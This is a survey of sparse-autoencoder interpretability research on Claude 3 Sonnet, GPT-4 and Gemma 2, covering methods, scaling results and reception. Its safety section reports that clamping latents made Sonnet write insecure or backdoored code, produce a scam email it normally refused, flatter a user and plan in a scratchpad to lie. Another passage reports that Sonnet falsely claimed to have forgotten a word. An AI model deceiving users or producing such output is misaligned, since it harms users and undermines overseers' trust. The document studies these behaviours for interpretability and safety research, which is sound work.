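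The code-error latent is harder to explain by word association. The researchers gave Sonnet the record of a Python session in which a correct function was about to add 1 and 2. With the latent clamped to 3 times its maximum, Sonnet continued with an error message stating that Python could not add two integers. The researchers also tested a version of the function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt". Sonnet normally predicts the error that Python would report, but with the latent clamped to −5 times its maximum it gave 3, the answer the function would have returned without the typo. When the prompt ended with the symbol that Python prints before a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The researchers warned that this rewrite depended on the details of the prompt.

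Steering with the latent for functions that add numbers caused a similarly specific mistake. Sonnet normally answers 2 when given a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With the latent clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

In the third case, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in the text it is reading. Sonnet falsely replied that it had. The latents active just before this reply included one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which activates most strongly on passages about people who feel torn. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum, Sonnet gave the word and replied that it could not forget information. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

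The case study rests on a single prompt, which is too little to conclude that Sonnet was conflicted about lying and that the latent revealed this. Using the latent to detect lies would also require knowing how often it is active when Sonnet is telling the truth, and a latent for dilemmas in general could well be active in many honest replies.

### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

Clamping shows what a latent can do when researchers force it to a high value. To see what latents contribute when Sonnet answers normally, Templeton and colleagues removed them one at a time, a test called ablation. They set a latent to zero at one token and measured how the model's next-token prediction changed. Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every active latent at every position, so they also used a cheaper estimate called attribution:

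attribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's preference for one answer over another changes as the activation moves slightly in a given direction. On two test prompts, a latent's attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablating it. Its activation alone had a correlation of only 0.12, so the most active latents are often not the ones that most affect the model's preference.

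One of the two prompts was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sonnet correctly continues it with "Sacramento", and the researchers compared this answer with "Albany", the most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are close to the steps a person would take, from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and then its capital, Sacramento. By strength of activation, the Lakers latent ranked only 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd.

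These latents might have mattered for any question about Bryant, so the researchers also asked for the biggest rival of his team, a question whose expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalry and competition, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This control makes the example much more convincing, because the latents that matter change with the question.

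But the researchers called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison answers, the method sometimes highlighted latents broadly related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, it mostly found latents tied to the input or output, with no intermediate steps. The researchers suspected that the interesting computation in those cases happens before or after the middle layer, the only layer for which they had a dictionary. The example also does not show how one latent leads to the next, because all five come from the same layer and each was tested only for its effect on the final answer.

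### Latents related to safety

The dictionaries contain far too many latents to read through, so the researchers searched for the ones they wanted. They recorded which latents were active on prompts about a topic, discarded those also active on contrasting prompts, and used automatically written descriptions to sort the rest. They then clamped some of what they found:

| Latent | Multiple of maximum | What Sonnet wrote |
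|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5 | A C program that copies text into a buffer one byte too short and never frees the memory |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | "She" or "her" as the usual way to refer to a nurse, with a comment about the profession's history |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | A plan to lie to the user, written in a scratchpad where it reasoned before answering |
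| Scam emails | 10 | An email asking for $1,000,000 |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Racist abuse, alternating with condemnation of itself for the abuse |
| Assistants in dialogue | −2 | A claim to be a person who is there to help |

The prompt for the scam email asked only for an email requesting money, without mentioning a scam, and Sonnet normally refused it. Another latent, for discussions of backdoors, made Sonnet write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. This latent also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Templeton and colleagues had some hope that this breadth could help with safety, because a dictionary trained on abstract discussion of a danger might also detect particular instances of it.

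To study how Sonnet represents itself, the researchers also asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and kept the most active latents that were not also active on a weather question. These included latents for ghosts and souls, an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, being trapped, people who say they are fine without meaning it, and fictional characters who realise they are fictional. The researchers concluded that Sonnet's representation of its assistant role draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. The dictionary's training text lacked assistant dialogue, which may have contributed to this impression, since the closest latents available came from stories and discussions about machines.

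The researchers cautioned that a latent for dangerous AI does not imply that Sonnet has malicious goals, and that a latent for consciousness does not imply that Sonnet is conscious. The first might activate when Sonnet explains that its training made it harmless. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are also different things. The researchers did not think the existence of these latents should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, because any varied training text includes material about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They thought it more important to learn when such latents activate, for example during jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

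When Sonnet was asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution to the word "cannot" at the start of its refusal was a general one for harmful content such as drugs, violence and abuse. This is better evidence than clamping that Sonnet uses the latent in ordinary operation, because the researchers did not alter the model. They still stressed that they had not shown any latent to be "actually" useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful.

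### A comparison with a few labelled examples

Researchers could already steer a model without a dictionary. They could collect text that shows a concept and text that does not, subtract the average activation on the second from the average on the first, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with latents in seven cases. They built each vector from the same one or two examples of each kind that had been enough to find the latent.

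For gender bias and agreement, the vectors steered about as well as the latents. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine), only the latents worked. The researchers could not interpret any of the vectors from the text that most strongly activated them.

This comparison favours latents in several ways. The researchers chose seven cases in which steering with a latent had already succeeded, so the latents were certain to do well. They adjusted the vectors' strength by hand and judged the results by eye. They also computed the vectors from very little data, and acknowledged that the older method might do as well or better with more examples. They left a rigorous comparison to future work.

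*Scaling Monosemanticity* argues for dictionaries mainly on other grounds. Training one takes a lot of compute, but it happens once and yields millions of directions, after which finding a useful latent takes a prompt or two. A dictionary can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the dilemma latent in the forgotten-word case, whereas a method that starts from labelled examples finds only what its labels describe. An earlier dispute over a model trained on the board game Othello illustrates this. Researchers first looked for directions that recorded whether a square held a black or a white piece, but the model's directions recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

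### Golden Gate Claude and the press

On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper, Anthropic put the bridge experiment online for 24 hours, letting anyone talk to a copy of Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) asked it for names for a pet pelican, got "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion, and called it "absurdly fun and weird".

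Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the page that introduced the demonstration, called it a "precise, surgical change", unlike prompting the model to play a bridge or fine-tuning it on new data. This accurately describes the intervention, which adds a single direction, but the effect was much less precise. The model mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions, whether or not it was relevant.

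Anthropic also made a stronger claim in its announcement than in the paper. It argued that latents are "likely to be a faithful part" of how Sonnet represents the world, because changing them changes the model's behaviour. In the paper's abstract, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating this. The paper's caution is better justified, because a strong effect at 10 times a latent's maximum is weak evidence about the latent's role at normal strength.

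Press coverage mostly echoed Anthropic's announcement. Billy Perrigo's TIME article, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (2024), presented the work as a discovery that could change this. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* cited the MIT professor Jacob Andreas in support of the hope that companies would soon have much more control over their models. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) was more guarded. Its reporter noted that the research was expensive, that each model might need its own catalogue of latents, and that the same controls could make a model more harmful in the wrong hands. Anthropic replied to the last concern that users cannot clamp latents, and that people with access to a model's weights already have much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

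### Researchers' criticism

Many researchers welcomed the result. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praised the method for working on a production model and singled out the code-error latent. But it also cautioned that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues knew of this weakness but worried little about it, and noted that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

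That view suits steering better than monitoring. Clamping the secrecy latent requires only its direction, but monitoring it for signs of deception means handling every weak activation, or choosing a cut-off and missing whatever falls below it. The paper's examples for the safety-related latents come from the 20 passages that activate each one most strongly, so they give little idea of the false alarms to expect.

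The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a broader complaint on the day the paper appeared. Two weeks earlier, Casper had published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, judged that the paper had fulfilled the first three, including a proof of concept on a useful type of task, but not the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could. Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction of probability p that came true and −p for each that did not, for a total of −0.74. The paper therefore fulfilled 0.74 fewer predictions than Casper's probabilities implied, a much milder verdict than the rest of the post.

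Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but objected that it relied on hand-picked demonstrations and did not compare its method with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. The researchers had already acknowledged much of this in the paper, saying that the Bryant example was cherry-picked and that they had not rigorously compared steering methods. Their random samples of latents partly answer the objection, but only on how easily people can interpret latents. They chose the steering examples by hand and did not report how often clamping a randomly chosen latent has the expected effect.

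When a commenter suggested that steering was a practical task, Casper replied that a fair test would fix a list of edits in advance and then use SAEs to make them. Casper also conceded that comparisons would be hard to design, because a dictionary needs so much compute before the first edit.

The most serious charge was "safety washing", Casper's term for the possibility that Anthropic's interpretability work might serve its reputation more than safety. Casper pointed to a policy memo stating that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem in AI, and thought that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to such claims. Commenters replied that the memo came from the venture capital firm a16z, and that Olah and the paper had both openly described what remained unsolved. Casper agreed that this was basically fair, but still thought that unqualified statements such as "Sparse autoencoders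 produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misconception that the problem had been solved.

Others defended Anthropic's choice of experiment. One commenter argued that outside researchers could use smaller models to test how useful SAEs are, but could not find out whether the method scales to a model like Sonnet. The same commenter would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating its methods within a year. Casper had asked for comparisons with rival methods on tasks chosen in advance. These did not require a model of Sonnet's size, and other researchers later ran such tests on Google's open dictionaries.

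## GPT-4, 2024: a dictionary of 16 million latents

OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 on 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper on Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained it while working on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied the long-term dangers of advanced AI. Most of their paper is about method, above all how to train very wide dictionaries without wasting latents and how to judge their quality. It presents few striking latents and no experiments in steering GPT-4.

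### The layer, the data and the TopK rule

The dictionary decomposes GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token. They also ran many experiments that needed less compute on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model OpenAI released in 2019. Dictionaries for its last layer looked worse than those for layer 8 of 12, so the team used layer 8 from then on.

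The researchers trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens of text, in contexts of 64 tokens, about a short paragraph. They acknowledged that contexts this short may not bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also rescaled every activation vector to length one, so that training would not give more weight to tokens with long vectors. In most layers of GPT-2 small, for example, the vector for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others.

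The dictionary uses the TopK rule instead of Anthropic's L1 penalty. TopK keeps only the k most active latents on each token, so the training loss is just the squared reconstruction error. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this kind of autoencoder in 2013.

TopK is meant to prevent shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues tested whether it does. They took trained dictionaries, kept the same latents active on each token, and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed the vector. In ReLU dictionaries these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. In TopK dictionaries the corrections were smaller and not consistently upward or downward. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so TopK must also help in some other way, perhaps by learning better directions.

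TopK also removes the need to search for a λ that gives the desired sparsity, which makes dictionaries of different widths much easier to compare. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary width.

TopK's drawback is that it uses the same number of latents for every token. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average. They found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, probably because the residual stream has accumulated more features by then, yet TopK gives them no more latents than earlier tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2024) instead applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token. This consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma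 2 2B.

A TopK dictionary also overfits to the k used in training. In the first version of the paper, when Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved at values slightly above the original k but became substantially worse at higher ones. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many active latents, fixed this but made the dictionary slightly worse at its original k. A single dictionary that worked at every k would be useful because nobody knows which k gives the most interpretable latents.

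### Two remedies for dead latents

TopK sets every latent outside the k largest to zero, and the reconstruction error does not update those latents. A latent that never makes the top k therefore stays dead. In an experiment on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, up to 90% died without countermeasures.

Gao and colleagues' first remedy was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent reads one direction from the activation (its row of the encoder matrix) and writes one into the reconstruction (its column of the decoder matrix). If both start out random, an active latent adds a vector unrelated to what it detected, which usually makes the reconstruction worse. With the transpose, every latent starts out reading and writing the same direction, though the two can diverge during training.

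The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK. It works as follows:

1. During training, flag a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.
2. Reconstruct the activation x as x̂ and compute the error that remains, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (512 of them in a typical run) and decode them into an estimate ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small coefficient such as 1/32, to the training loss.

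The extra step trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, until some become useful enough to enter the top k. It reuses the encoder's output and adds only about 10% to the computation required for training.

With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, leaving about 15 million alive. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet was twice as wide but had fewer than 12 million live latents. AuxK may explain much of the difference, since Anthropic's April notes had independently recommended the same initialization and two thirds of the latents in its dictionary were still dead. But the dictionaries also differ in activation rule, layer and model, so this comparison is not enough to determine how much AuxK contributed.

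AuxK acts on any latent that activates less than about once in 10 million tokens, so it partly guarantees a good result on the usual test for dead latents. The test doesn't measure whether the revived latents correspond to anything in GPT-4.

The dictionary's size also caused engineering problems. Gao and colleagues split the 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts across many processors and wrote routines that skip the inactive latents. A simple implementation could have been ten times slower at this scale.

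### How the error falls with compute, width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues measured scaling in two ways. In the first, following Anthropic, they fixed a compute budget and looked for the lowest error it could buy. On GPT-4 the results fit

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where the error is the share of variance left unexplained and C is the compute spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute removes about 18% of the second term and none of the first. Taken far beyond the budgets they tested, the formula predicts that a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave 15% of the variance unexplained.

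They considered this first method "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute is the right target for a language model, because people train it for its predictions, but they train a dictionary for its latents. A wider dictionary can reach a lower error just by having more latents to choose from, even if those latents are no better.

The second method was therefore to train each dictionary until it stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Doubling the width requires about 57% more tokens and, since each token also takes twice as much compute to process, about three times the compute. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. The researchers did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary until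 it stopped improving, so they left it out of the fit.

For dictionaries that they did train to convergence, one formula describes the error for any width n and number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The important constant in it is γ, which ties width to sparsity: because γ is negative, extra width helps more when more latents are active. The second term does not contain n at all, so no amount of width reduces it. It does fall slightly as k rises, because η is negative. At a width of 100,000 latents the formula gives:

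| Active latents (k) | Error that width can reduce | Error that width cannot reduce | Total | Cut in the reducible part from doubling the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 11% |
| 128 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 512 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 18% |

The formula fit much worse without the irreducible term. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the error to approach zero because an infinitely wide dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspected that activations contain parts that range from highly structured to almost random, and that extra latents barely reduce the error on the least structured parts. To test this, they trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations.

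If the floor consists of noise, it does not matter much for interpretability. It would be more worrying if, as Zaher and colleagues proposed, activations lie on curved surfaces, which a few straight directions can only approximate. The missing part would then have structure, and the model may well use it. When Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces, curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. In the few layers of Gemma 2 with enough dictionaries to estimate a floor, the floors were higher where their account predicted. The benefit of width also differs from layer to layer, so the constants that OpenAI fitted at one layer of GPT-4 may not hold at others.

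A smooth scaling law is weak evidence of what the new latents represent. Michaud and colleagues showed that such a law can arise whether the new latents capture rarer features or divide common continuous features more finely.

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and training set-up but differ in size. With 32 active latents, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their dictionaries' error fell more slowly as width grew.

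### Four tests of quality

Since low error is not the goal, Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures. They ran only two of them on GPT-4:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted loss | How much worse the model predicts text from reconstructed activations | Yes | Yes |
| Probe tasks | Whether some latent matches each of 61 known properties | Yes | Yes |
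| Simple explanations | Whether a short text pattern predicts when a latent is active | Yes | No |
| Sparsity of ablation effects | Whether removing a latent changes few of the model's outputs | Yes | No |

Wider dictionaries generally did better on all four metrics. Raising k, the number of active latents, improved the probe and ablation results but made latents harder to explain with simple patterns. On GPT-2 small, most of these trends did not hold at k = 512, which is close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. At that setting, many latents are active on a large share of tokens.

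TopK beat ReLU by a wider margin on substituted loss than on reconstruction error. This held for both models, although the researchers were less confident in the GPT-4 runs.

The probe test measures whether a dictionary contains latents for properties one would expect a good dictionary to find. Each of its 61 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, whether a review is positive or whether a person is an athlete. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each latent and kept the best result. On GPT-4, the scores improved throughout training, although the dictionary was trained without the labels, and they were better than those from the same procedure applied to single coordinates of the residual stream. But single coordinates are a weak baseline, and a wide dictionary also has more candidates from which to pick the best. Gao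 and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were noisy and that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Gao and colleagues wanted an explanation method that would penalize overly broad descriptions, but having GPT-4 simulate every latent was too expensive. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, which describes a latent by short patterns of tokens that can include wildcards. It takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced without losing the activation. They then measured precision, the share of the pattern's matches on which the latent is active, and recall, the share of the latent's activations that the pattern catches. They reported a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for a latent that activates on pranks and puns, and 0.06 and 0.05 for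 one that activates in the middle of number strings and usernames.

They also combined this test with the first one by replacing every latent's real activation in GPT-2 small with the value its pattern predicted, decoding the result and running the rest of the model on it. In the best case the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the current token, but most of what the dictionary captured was lost. Simple token patterns can describe latents only crudely, so this result is a lower bound on how much people could explain, and the true figure may be much higher.

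The last test removes one latent at one token and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change, at that position and later ones. The researchers estimated the effective number of affected outputs as (sum of absolute changes)² ÷ (sum of squared changes), which equals m if the removal changes m scores by equal amounts and no others. Removing a latent affected 10–14% of all outputs by this measure, against 60% for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream. Random changes would give about 64%. A tenth of all outputs is still a lot, but latents have much more specific effects than coordinates do.

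The tests of individual latents cover only GPT-2 small, and the evidence about individual GPT-4 latents is mostly informal. Gao and colleagues found that most latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. In GPT-4 they found more sophisticated latents, such as ones that respond to one concept in several languages or to algebraic rings, a topic in abstract mathematics. But they wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

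### How 98.2% and 10% describe the same dictionary

The researchers substituted the dictionary's reconstructions into GPT-4 and measured the model's loss. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual "loss recovered" scale, but the same loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The usual scale makes most losses look small because its zero point is a model with its residual stream ablated. But language models improve slowly with compute, so a small rise in loss can equal the gap between a model and one trained with ten times as much compute.

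For other dictionaries too, the share of loss recovered depends on the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* lists a GPT-2 small dictionary with 768 latents, as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It recovers 91.5% of the loss when the baseline replaces activations with zeros, but 87.6% when the baseline replaces them with their average.

The 10% figure is the more informative of the two because it compares the damaged model with one that somebody might use. Two models with the same average loss can fail on different texts, and the missing part of the activations might matter more for some abilities than for others, so the figure does not mean that the dictionary captures a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge. It also covers only one layer, and outsiders cannot recompute it without OpenAI's records of how loss fell with compute across the GPT-4 series. Anthropic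 published no equivalent for Sonnet.

### What OpenAI released and what it left open

OpenAI released its training code, a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a public viewer that shows the passages that activate latents in GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, also hosts the GPT-2 dictionaries on its page *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024). OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 dictionary, so nobody else can check its dead-latent count or test its latents on new text. The weights would have been of limited use to outsiders anyway, because they have no access to GPT-4's activations.

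The only steering results are also for GPT-2 small. The researchers searched a dictionary of 131,072 for latents that affected a chosen behaviour, using attribution, as Anthropic had, and found one for profanity. Clamping it to negative values made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. OpenAI planned to test monitoring and steering on its frontier models later.

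OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledged the dictionary's limits. Many latents activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode, and the researchers had no good way to check an interpretation. The dictionary also finds features at only one point in the model, and it doesn't show how GPT-4 computes them or uses them afterward.

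OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents, which would be hard even with the new recipe. If the convergence trend in its scaling results held, a dictionary of a billion latents would need about 15 times the training tokens and roughly 900 times the compute of the 16-million-latent dictionary, which OpenAI had not been able to finish training.

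### Reception and later use

The press treated the work as a companion to Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* repeated most of OpenAI's caveats along with its examples, including latents for human flaws and price increases. Researchers were mainly interested in the training method, and the machine learning conference ICLR chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

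One author said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that the team had been fairly confident before the large run, because TopK had beaten every alternative in small experiments. The author hoped that a reliable recipe would help the field reach the limits of SAEs sooner, "with less second guessing about autoencoder quality". The author named two of these limits, that SAEs might not capture circular features efficiently and that dictionaries for the residual stream are not quite the right tool for tracing a model's computations, and thought they might take a year or two to work out.

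By then OpenAI had disbanded the superalignment team behind the paper, less than a year after announcing the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team and co-authored the paper, left OpenAI before the paper appeared. Leike, who had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), went to Anthropic. Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting the work after Leike and Sutskever left.

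The recipe remained in use after the team disbanded. The open-source library dictionary_learning includes OpenAI's TopK design, which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took as its starting point. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied TopK and the auxiliary loss to vision models, and OpenAI reused both for a GPT-4o dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

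The auxiliary loss has spread furthest, often to designs without a fixed k. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, adds it to BatchTopK dictionaries and weakens it when few latents are dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders that span several layers, with a single limit on how many dead latents are selected across all layers.

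## Gemma Scope, 2024: open dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of their Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries private. On 31 July 2024, eight weeks after OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind publicly released the weights of its dictionaries for Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight language models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total.

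### Why hundreds of dictionaries

Gemma Scope has nearly as many latents in total as Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet, but spreads them over every layer of the 2B and 9B models. A dictionary at one layer can show what the model represents there, but not how the model computed it. Templeton and colleagues encountered this limit with the Kobe Bryant question.

Circuit analysis identifies which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and in what order. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already traced circuits through latents in smaller models, and the DeepMind team wanted others to be able to do this in larger ones. That requires a dictionary at each point where the model passes information on, so the team considered a comprehensive suite essential.

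Cost was the other consideration. Finding a steering vector or training a linear probe takes little compute, but few groups outside industry can afford to train hundreds of SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that releasing Google DeepMind's SAEs would save others from repeatedly training their own. Earlier open releases had covered small or old models such as GPT-2 small, or only parts of newer ones, such as three layers of Mistral 7B.

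The disadvantage is that each dictionary is fairly small. If the frequency cut-off that Templeton and colleagues found on Sonnet carries over to Gemma, a dictionary of 131,072 latents will mostly miss concepts that appear less than once in a novel's length of text. Gemma Scope is therefore better suited to studying how layers interact than to cataloguing rare concepts.

### Sites, widths and sparsity

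Each layer of the 2B and 9B models has dictionaries at three sites:

- the attention block's output, taken before the step that mixes its heads (the parallel units that each gather information from earlier tokens), so that each head's contribution stays separate
- the MLP's output
- the residual stream after the MLP has added to it

The team also trained wider dictionaries at a few layers, and a handful of dictionaries for the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and chat. Layers are numbered from zero.

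| Model | Sites and layers | Widths | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All three sites, all 26 layers | 16,384 and 65,536 | 4 and 8 billion |
| 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 32,768, 131,072, 262,144 and 524,288 | 8 billion |
| 2B | Residual stream, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion |
| 9B | All three sites, all 42 layers | 16,384 and 131,072 | 4 and 8 billion |
| 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 32,768, 65,536, 262,144 and 524,288 | 8 billion |
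| 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion |
| 27B | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131,072 | 8 billion |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 | 4 and 8 billion |

Each row and width has several dictionaries with different sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the download page for the 2B residual-stream dictionaries, includes versions for layer 12 at a width of 262,144 with L0 values of 11, 21, 36, 121 and 243. Users can choose a sparsity to suit their purpose or check whether a result depends on it.

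All the dictionaries use JumpReLU, with a penalty of λ for each active latent. The thresholds learn only from pre-activations that fall within a small window around them, so the team had to choose the window's width. Too wide a window gave sparse dictionaries that reconstructed activations less well, while too narrow a window made the signal so noisy that the thresholds failed to train and the dictionaries were not sparse. The team chose a width that was a good compromise at several layers and sites and used it for every run.

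Activation vectors can be hundreds of times longer at one site than at another, so the researchers rescaled the activations at each site before training, much as Anthropic had. This let them use the same settings everywhere. After training, they built the scaling into the weights so that users don't need to rescale anything.

The training text came from the same mix as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. It was in sequences of 1,024 tokens, while OpenAI had used sequences of 64.

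### Storing and sharing the activations

Training an SAE requires the model's activations on billions of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 once and saved the activations to disk, because they estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than computing them again. Eight billion tokens at one site of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project used about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The team shuffled the activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would help little, but did not check. Reading the data became the bottleneck, since a single SAE for the 9B model needs more than a gibibyte per second. They therefore set up servers that each read one slice of the data and passed it to every training run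 for that site, whatever the run's width or sparsity. A run that fell behind could fetch the batches it had missed.

Training a single dictionary was fairly quick. One with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Because the project trained thousands of dictionaries, it used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, or about 15% of what Google had spent on Gemma 2 9B. Templeton and colleagues expected a complete account of Sonnet to take much more compute, which is consistent with these figures because Gemma Scope covers every layer without trying to find every feature.

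### Loss at the three sites

Lieberum and colleagues measured fidelity mainly by substituted loss, which they reported as an increase in loss rather than a percentage of loss recovered. They used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

At the same L0, residual-stream dictionaries consistently raised the loss more than attention or MLP dictionaries, although all three left about the same share of the variance unexplained. The researchers suspected that this reflects the sites more than the dictionaries. Later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so even a small error there can raise the loss a lot. One MLP usually contributes only a small part of that stream, so a poor reconstruction of its output may have little effect. A small increase in loss is therefore weaker evidence of quality for an MLP dictionary than for a residual-stream one.

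Measurements on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, and on the Neuronpedia page for layer 9 of the 9B model, give an idea of the amounts involved. Both dictionaries cover the residual stream and have 16,384 latents:

| Measure | 2B, layer 12 | 9B, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 79% |
| Loss of the intact model | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.05 | 2.83 |
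| Loss with the activation ablated | 12.44 | 12.44 |

The 2B dictionary, with an L0 of 80, raises the loss by 0.11, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability. With the 9B dictionary the drop is about 3%, even though the two dictionaries explain similar shares of the variance. Both would score about 99% or higher on the "loss recovered" scale, which hides the difference.

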